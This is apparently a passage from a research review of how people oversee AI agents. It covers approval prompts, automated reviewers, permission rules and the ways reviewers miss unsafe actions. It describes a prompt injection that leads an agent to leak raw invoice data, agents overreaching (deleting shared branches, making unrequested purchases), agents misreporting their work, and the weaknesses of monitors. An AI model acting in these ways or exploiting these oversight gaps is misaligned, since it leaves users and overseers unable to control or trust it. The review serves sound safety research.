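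The effect of several reminders at one appointment fits overload, but patients who trigger many reminders are often very ill, and a doctor may have good reason to postpone a routine vaccination. The effect of repeats fits either explanation, because a repeated reminder takes attention and rarely contains anything new. Nanji and colleagues' results do not fit a simple version of the true-alert account well. On the same assumption about accepted alerts, about 29% of the allergy alerts and 91% of the kidney alerts deserved action. Doctors who had learned how reliable each type was would have overridden far more of the allergy alerts. They may instead have formed one opinion of the whole system, in which case frequent poor alerts would also make them trust the good ones less.

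Adding true alerts would directly test whether the main problem is overload or too few true alerts. People should respond to a smaller share of alerts if the main problem is overload, and to a larger share if it is too few true alerts. Removing false alerts can't settle the question because we would expect an improvement under either explanation.

### What happened when hospitals interrupted less

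Designers have usually taken that second approach. Shah and colleagues (2006), in *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, let only the more serious drug alerts interrupt the doctor. The software displayed the other 71% on screen without requiring a response. Doctors accepted 67% of the alerts that still interrupted them. That is high given the override rates in van der Sijs and colleagues' review, but Shah and colleagues had no comparison group.

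*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same source of warnings about drug interactions. One handled alerts differently depending on their severity, while the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so its 100% does not measure the doctors' attention.

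The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a doctor who accepts an alert hasn't necessarily made the right decision. If a hospital hides the alerts that doctors accept least often, its acceptance rate will rise even if doctors behave as before. To show that decisions improved, a study would have to check the doctors' orders, including those that no longer trigger an interruption.

### What an agent can do differently

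The drug alerts in these studies follow fixed rules and appear when the doctor places an order. An agent can instead hold an optional question until the person finishes what they are doing, and Bailey and Konstan's results suggest that a delay of seconds may be enough. To do this, the agent has to detect when the person has finished. The end of a coding agent's own step is not a reliable sign, because the person may be halfway through a different job in another window. Software that tries to detect a good moment can help, although McFarlane's mediated method, which only counted jumpers, did no better than immediate interruption at protecting the game. A flash on screen that let the player choose when to respond worked better.

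Batching suits questions about the same case. An agent that needs the call log checked and the word "promptly" defined can ask for both in one message, so the manager has to recall the case only once. Putting ten unrelated refunds in one message saves her some interruptions, but she still has to understand ten cases, and she can easily approve them all with one click.

An agent can avoid repeating a request more easily than a hospital alert can, because it can check whether the person has already answered, as in Zhang and colleagues' memory-guided review. It can also look for the answer elsewhere. If it has to ask again, it can explain what has changed.

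A low share of true alerts may be a worse problem for agents than for hospitals. If 1 approval request in 100 is bad, a reviewer has far less reason to expect a problem than a doctor who sees an allergy alert. Suppose a standing rule allows 80 of the harmless requests without asking. The reviewer sees the other 20, of which one is bad, so the share of bad requests rises from 1% to 5% and the interruption load falls by 80%. Both accounts of ignored alerts imply that she will do better, as long as the rule doesn't also let the bad request through.

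The rate at which doctors override alerts can't predict how often reviewers will wrongly approve an agent's requests. A doctor chose the prescription before the alert appeared and usually knows the patient, so even a hasty override follows some thought about the decision. An agent proposes the action itself, and the reviewer may know nothing about the case until the request arrives, so if she approves it without reading, no person has considered the decision.

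## Experiments on the evidence shown with a request

A reviewer who first learns of a case from the request can judge it only by what the request contains and what she looks up herself. In experiments, people who saw more evidence wrongly approved fewer requests, but they also took longer and wrongly refused more. Explanations have helped less, because they often make people more willing to accept whatever an AI system proposes.

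### Explanations that make people agree

Most experiments on explanations study AI advice, not requests from agents. A person has a question to answer, an AI system suggests an answer, and researchers count how often the person accepts correct and incorrect suggestions.

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often.

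Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school entrance test. Some groups of about 100 saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

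On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert had written them.

Those averages combine opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions, where an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from this to rely on the AI less.

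An explanation that supports only the AI's answer can also draw attention away from the evidence against it. Some reviews began with praise and ended with complaints, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop before reaching the complaints. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the best evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall. The highlights gave them more reason to doubt the AI, but they still had to find the right answer themselves.

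People's opinions of the help did not reliably reflect its value. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert highlights for both sides in doubtful cases found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the highlights did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers had also adjusted the confidence scores to match the AI's real error rate, so the scores were better than many agents could provide.

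### Thinking before seeing the answer

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer could make them think about the question first. Psychologists call such a device a cognitive forcing function. One example is a checklist that a doctor must complete before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices with 199 people. Each person saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

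Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing an answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to request it. The results for these three forcing devices did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
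| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing devices reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI at all. The averages also imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and about 67% with a forcing device. This loss nearly cancelled the gain on the AI's mistakes. If the AI had been wrong on 1 meal in 100 instead of 1 in 4, the same changes in accuracy would have reduced the total number of right answers.

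Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that reviewers might turn forcing devices off. Their evidence is mostly a correlation between ratings and performance. In direct comparisons, people rated the forcing devices as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust, preference and difficulty could have been due to chance.

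*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans that an AI system proposes, and notes that too much friction can add mental effort and make people perform worse. Forcing devices are also harder to use with approval requests than with advice, because the reviewer has to see the proposed action to judge it. For the refund, the software could still show the manager clause 4.2 and the dates, ask whether the claim meets the policy, and only then show the agent's recommendation.

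### Making the check cheaper

Reading an explanation can take as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is why many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

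They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

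Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, because following the highlighted line took far less effort than solving the maze. It did not reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes. The written list contained the same route but was tedious to trace, and people who received it accepted about as many wrong answers as people who received no explanation.

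The researchers then made the mistakes easier to spot by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people relied less on the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which supports the view that they weigh effort against reward. In a final study, people valued the AI's help more when its explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder.

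How a request presents its evidence can therefore matter as much as the evidence itself. Attaching a 12-page call log to a refund request is like writing out the route, while opening the same log at the customer's call on 4 March is like highlighting it. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A call log can prove that the customer phoned, but the manager still has to decide whether a call the next day counts as prompt.

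### What a robot should include in its question

An explanation of advice only has to help someone judge an answer, but a machine that asks for information also has to make sure the person understands the question. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) studied this problem in robots that ask for help from people who are not supervising them.

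In two later experiments, the three researchers varied four things a robot could include in its question: a description of its surroundings, its own best guess, how uncertain it was, and feedback about the sensor readings behind the guess. A hidden researcher operated the robot. In the first, people helped a toy robot recognise the shapes of building blocks, and in the second, they helped a full-sized mobile robot work out where it was.

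The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments and did better than the one that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. Most request formats that companies publish for agents rest on the same kind of expert judgement, so a company should test a format on its own reviewers before relying on it.

### Four versions of an approval request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, directly tested the evidence in approval requests for actions that look harmless alone but break an instruction when combined with earlier steps. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv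 to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and can't tell from the file's name what it contains.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests like this, for a total of 960. Half the requests were unsafe. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The exact-action prompt added the details of the tool call.
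- The log added the user's original instructions and a full list of events in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
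| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

People with the ledger approved less than half as many unsafe requests as people with the conventional prompt. Even when shown all the relevant facts, they approved nearly one unsafe request in four. They also took twice as long, reported a much higher workload and refused more legitimate requests.

### More information or better organisation

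The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Information accounts for 22.5 of those points, which is the difference between the conventional prompt and the log. The remaining 8.3 points are the difference between the log and the ledger, which contain the same facts and differ only in how they organise them.

The evidence that better organisation reduces unsafe approvals is weak. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger could have prevented about three in five of the unsafe approvals that people made with the log, or it could have slightly increased them. If the true effect is about eight points, a study would need roughly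 four or five times as many people per interface to have a good chance of detecting it.

People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. This was the ledger's clearest advantage, although the interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 11 seconds. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the ledger, 82% compared with 77%, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

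The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the ledger, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The benefit of more information also depends on what the reviewer already knows. People who saw the conventional prompt didn't see the user's instructions, so they had no grounds to refuse some unsafe requests. A person who supervises her own agent usually remembers what she told it and may gain less from seeing the instructions again. A manager who reviews requests from an agent someone else set up is much like the volunteers, who didn't know the instructions unless the prompt showed them.

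### Four design principles

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four principles. The first is to restate the user's intent by quoting the original instruction word for word. For the refund, the manager would see all of clause 4.2, including the condition about prompt reporting.

They also tie the request to the exact action. The interface shows the tool, file and recipient from the recorded tool call instead of the agent's description, and the software checks again if any of these change after the review. Even when people see the exact command, they may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of 290 incident reports about agents and files involved prompts that showed commands without their effects. For example, a command to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

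The third principle is therefore that the designer should state the combined consequence. In the invoice example, the ledger shows the reviewer that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The ledger doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. For the refund, the equivalent might be "This would pay 4,000 dollars on a claim made 41 days after delivery, with no confirmed earlier report."

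The fourth principle is to keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the events behind each claim, and the interface marks where evidence is missing. This principle follows from the maze experiments, since a reviewer has little reason to check a stated consequence rather than trust it when checking is tedious.

### When unsafe requests are rare

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers would see. The table below applies the study's approval rates to 1,000 requests of which 10 are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues did not make this calculation or the ones that follow it.

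| Interface | Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | Legitimate requests refused, of 990 | Time | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours | 91.2% |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours | 89.7% |
| Log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours | 87.3% |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours | 85.7% |

With the ledger, people stop about 3 more unsafe actions than with the conventional prompt, but they wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and take nearly 5 more hours. In the study, overall accuracy was 68% with the conventional prompt and 81% with the ledger. Here, the conventional prompt leads to more right answers, and the ledger would do better only if at least 16% of requests were unsafe.

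The calculation assumes that people would approve and refuse requests at the same rates if unsafe requests were rare, which is doubtful. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe, so the table may overstate the number of wrong refusals and understate the number of unsafe approvals. The time estimates also use the median decision time as the average, which is too low if a few decisions take very long.

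Whether the ledger is worth using depends on how much an unsafe action would lose. For each extra unsafe action stopped, reviewers make about 19 wrong refusals and do an hour and a half of work. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a shop 50 dollars in complaints and rework, and a reviewer's time costs 40 dollars an hour. The ledger then saves money if an unsafe refund would lose the shop more than about 1,000 dollars. With these invented figures, it would be worth using for the espresso machine but not for a 40-dollar kettle.

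A shop could also send people only the doubtful requests. The ledger works with a monitor, a program that compares each proposed action with the user's instructions and the recorded events. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate cases. It raised an alert or reported missing evidence for 113 of the unsafe cases and 7 of the legitimate ones.

At those rates, the monitor would send about 67 of the 1,000 requests to a person, and 14% of those 67 would be unsafe. If she decided as the volunteers did with the ledger, about 3 unsafe actions would go ahead, she would wrongly refuse about 8 legitimate ones, and the work would take under 40 minutes. All three figures are lower than if she reviewed all 1,000 requests with the conventional prompt. The estimate is optimistic because the monitor had complete records in that test, and the test cases were scripted variations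 on a small number of attacks.

### Reviewing finished work

People also need evidence when they review an agent's completed task and decide whether to accept it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such reviews, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots in a trace.

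In the first study, people used the agent for several jobs at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with day tickets. They found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. Of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed.

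The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
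| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this. The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong result, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent reads the wrong line of a web page, and a flowchart doesn't show that kind of mistake. Some people also accepted a wrong result because they saw evidence alongside it and didn't notice that the evidence didn't support the answer.

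The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Each person reviewed some results with this interface and others with a close version of the existing one. They found errors in an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the other, but the interval for this effect includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people.

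Their confidence changed more than their accuracy. The table shows average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Person's decision | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the existing interface, people who accepted a wrong result were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one. The two groups were about equally confident with the new interface, so an organisation could no longer use low confidence to choose which accepted results to check again. The samples are small, and the interval for the rise in confidence after accepting a wrong result only just excludes zero.

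By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The two studies used different tasks, so many things could explain the difference. One likely reason is that the ledger's statements were all true, while the new interface sometimes showed a green tick beside a requirement the agent had not met.

### Who selects the evidence

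Those false ticks came from the agent's trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the summaries by hand from that trace, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the interface showed it to people as complete, as though someone had checked it.

The same thing happened with the pizza order in the first study. One person asked for two side dishes as well, and the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket. The person believed the log, although the basket in the browser contained only two items. The browser was on the same screen, but the log was easier to read.

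Such errors may be unintentional, but an attacker can also exploit people's trust in an agent's account. A 2026 study by Li and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver, a program designed to follow the agent's wording. A separate, trustworthy display of the action didn't protect it unless the software removed or withheld the agent's explanation. The same would happen to a person who relied on the agent's wording in this way, but the simulation doesn't show how many people would.

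A separate recorder logs each tool call and its effects, so the ledger doesn't rely on the agent's account. The monitor tracks which files the agent built from which sources. If an agent reads the raw invoice rows and then writes a new file, the monitor treats that file as derived from those rows, even if the agent copied nothing from them. This makes it harder for an agent to hide where a file came from, but it can cause false alarms.

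The reviewer then has to trust the monitor, and Hossain and colleagues call the consequence statement "a new point of trust". The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, and 51 when some records were missing. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instructions, it caught only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for the user's own words.

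None of these experiments tested evidence that an agent had deliberately selected to win approval. In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with a route that exposed the error, and Hossain and colleagues used only accurate consequence statements. An agent that quoted only the favourable half of clause 4.2 would leave out the part that could expose its error. These benefits may therefore not carry over to requests in which the agent picks the evidence. Hossain and colleagues propose testing next whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

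A company can reduce the agent's influence by having software select the core documents by a fixed rule, such as always including the full policy clause and the delivery record. A field for unknowns also helps. One participant in the second trace study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two summaries conveyed unwarranted confidence in results.

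Omissions are harder to catch when the agent never looked for the missing evidence. A recorder can list every page an agent opened, but it can't identify a better source that the agent ignored. Several people in the third trace study said they would still want a search engine to check whether anything was missing. A reviewer who can open the call log has a similar safeguard if she has time to use it.

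## Experiments on repeated approvals and their alternatives

A developer who approves a coding agent's commands one at a time may make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, nearly all about harmless commands. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, half the requests were unsafe. Two experiments from August 2026 tested how well people handle a series of approval requests and compared their decisions with automated review. One of the two also compared them with standing rules. Two other experiments compared ways of supervising an agent through a longer task.

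### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

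The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%) and approved it in the other 86.4%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer did equally well throughout a session.

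Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The fall could be due to overload or to too few true alerts, the two explanations given for ignored hospital alerts. Some testers may also have reached 50 prompts because they clicked quickly from the start. The right remedy depends on the cause, because regular breaks would help tired reviewers but not those who have learned to expect nothing wrong.

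### What a person adds to the reviewer

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both approved it, together they would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). People would have to keep answering every prompt to block those six extra commands.

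The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, or 14%. The testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, much as the two language models in Shaikh's paper tended to fail the same programming problems.

A company could do much worse by letting people overrule the reviewer. If the reviewer only flagged commands, and people approved them as readily as these testers approved ordinary prompts, 800 of the 937 flagged commands would run. A warning would probably make people more careful, but the testers didn't see one.

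### How the reviewer decides, and when it asks

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect those changes later. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge what an action would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. The reviewer also treats anything the agent chose as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The reviewer would block this because the user may have meant only the copies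 on their own computer.

More than twenty default rules list actions to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk or turning off logging. Companies can add their own rules and name the systems they trust. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some supporting evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account of its actions. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the reviewer sees which changes are at risk.

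When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method, although it may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it has no way to reach a user, it stops.

Wrong blocks alone should rarely trigger these limits. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions, an agent would need about 5,000 actions to collect 20 wrong blocks. An agent that reaches the limit sooner is probably attempting things it shouldn't, or doing work that the company's settings don't cover. The decision then passes to a person who may be well into a session, when Anthropic's testers blocked the fewest dangerous commands. The request should at least include what the reviewer blocked and why.

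A person can still have information the reviewer lacks. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the reviewer had let through and found that in most cases it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer might take that as permission to overwrite the shared history. The user knows whether they meant that. The 1,053 testers could not use such knowledge, because their command was dangerous whatever anyone had asked for. A person may therefore add more than 0.6 points when the right decision depends on what the user wanted.

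### Limits of the 1,053-tester study

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. In an October update, it extended the change to most of its Claude apps. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the share of harmless commands that the testers and the reviewer blocked. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but Anthropic's earlier test found a low rate of wrong blocks, so this is unlikely to explain the result.

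The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and a developer who did would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and a developer with a deadline has reasons to approve requests without reading them closely.

Finally, the testers had little information to judge beyond the text of a command. Fuller approval screens reduced unsafe approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so the 13.6% figure is best read as applying to people who see a bare prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if they review those changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed routine prompts.

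### Setting the rules in advance

A person can also reduce the number of requests by deciding some of them beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who had no software background. Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and in the other seven the assistant overreached by attempting something the user hadn't requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

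One group approved or denied every action. Another had an automated reviewer, a language model that allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it could not block an action. The remaining group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

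| Average result | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After adjusting for the type and order of actions, Yan found that people with standing rules blocked less overreach than people who approved each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

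Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. The gap between standing rules and approval of each action was slightly larger, at 25 points, among randomly assigned participants.

Automated review reduced the number of requests without improving people's answers. With automated review, 70% of requests were for overreaching actions, compared with 39% when people saw every action. People spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, but they didn't block more overreach. If the automated reviewer had instead blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

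### Rules that settled very little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" in all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the approval request, so these people still had to make most of the decisions during the day.

The group faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133. So the participants personally approved 90% of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

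The standing-rules group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the group without rules, if they had refused requests as often as the people who approved every action. They lost protection mainly because of the answers they gave during the day. Yan can't say why those answers were worse. People who have just set rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, although the study didn't test this. The standing-rules group didn't report feeling more in control than the other groups, since ratings of control were high under all three designs.

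Stating their preferences in advance didn't protect people much either. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain things without being asked. They later approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had marked "never".

The participants' own "allow" and "never" rules account for only about two of the 7.1 requests saved. The other five were saved because five of the 18 actions belonged to none of the four categories and ran automatically.

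Setting the rules took about 31 seconds, judging by the published totals. Including that time, standing rules took an estimated 13 seconds less than approving each action, but the 95% interval runs from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. On a second day with similar actions and no rules to set, people would spend about 98 seconds answering requests instead of 142. The study covered only one day, so it can't show whether people would keep the same rules or answer the same way.

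### Making a rule narrow enough

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. For spending, "never" would have blocked the airport ride, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Private information was the only category where "never" would have had no drawback, because both actions in it overreached. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", but they could not have known which actions were coming.

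Narrower rules could settle more cases. Yan suggests that the software look for patterns in a person's answers and propose a rule for her to confirm, such as allowing messages to a recipient she has repeatedly approved. For the shop, a rule might allow refunds below 50 dollars within 30 days of delivery and have the agent ask about the rest. But rules based on past approvals repeat any mistakes in those approvals. Participants in the standing-rules group approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, so software that learned from them would propose rules that allow such actions.

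The software also has to identify which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorise each tool from its description. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. These errors didn't affect the experiment, which used categories that Yan had checked in advance. But the program doesn't use the details of each call, so it can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one.

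A developer who tires of prompts may set a rule that is much too broad, such as allowing a coding agent to run any Python script, which lets it do almost anything. Claude Code suspends such rules while the automated reviewer is on, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter.

### Why Yan's participants blocked more

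People who approved every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the bad requests, compared with 14% for Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who approved every action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Wording | Text of a command | Plain description of the action |
| Number of requests | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
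| Main task | Coding, with prompts along the way | Deciding what the assistant may do |
| What made a request bad | Clear danger | The user hadn't asked for it |

Session length can explain only a small part of the gap, because Anthropic's testers blocked just 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The wording of the requests probably matters more. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is easy to understand, while a dangerous command may look like any other line of code to someone in a hurry. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers blocked 45% of unsafe requests even with the bare conventional prompt, so poor information alone is unlikely to have brought Anthropic's testers down to 14%.

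Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, like Yan's participants, saw many bad requests, and their only task was to judge requests. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request while trying to finish a coding job. The rarity of bad requests and the competing task are therefore the most likely main causes, but neither study varied them separately. Yan's results for automated review don't establish the effect of rarity, because bad requests were common in every group.

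The measures also differ, because an approval in Yan's study is not always a mistake in the way that approving a clearly dangerous command is. Approving $12 travel insurance could be a sensible choice, and someone might refuse it because they don't want to pay for it, without noticing that the assistant overstepped. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would consider harmful, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

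The returns manager has something in common with both groups. Like Yan's participants, she reads requests in plain language about matters she understands. But if only 1 refund in 100 is bad and she has other work waiting, Yan's 60% is probably too optimistic for her.

### Where to place checks in a long task

Many agents ask for no approval during a task and let the user check only the final result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the points during a task when a check would save the most time. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result was wrong, participants usually went through the record from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo everything from that step. Checking only at the end can therefore lead to a long search and a lot of repeated work, but each extra check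 takes time even when nothing is wrong.

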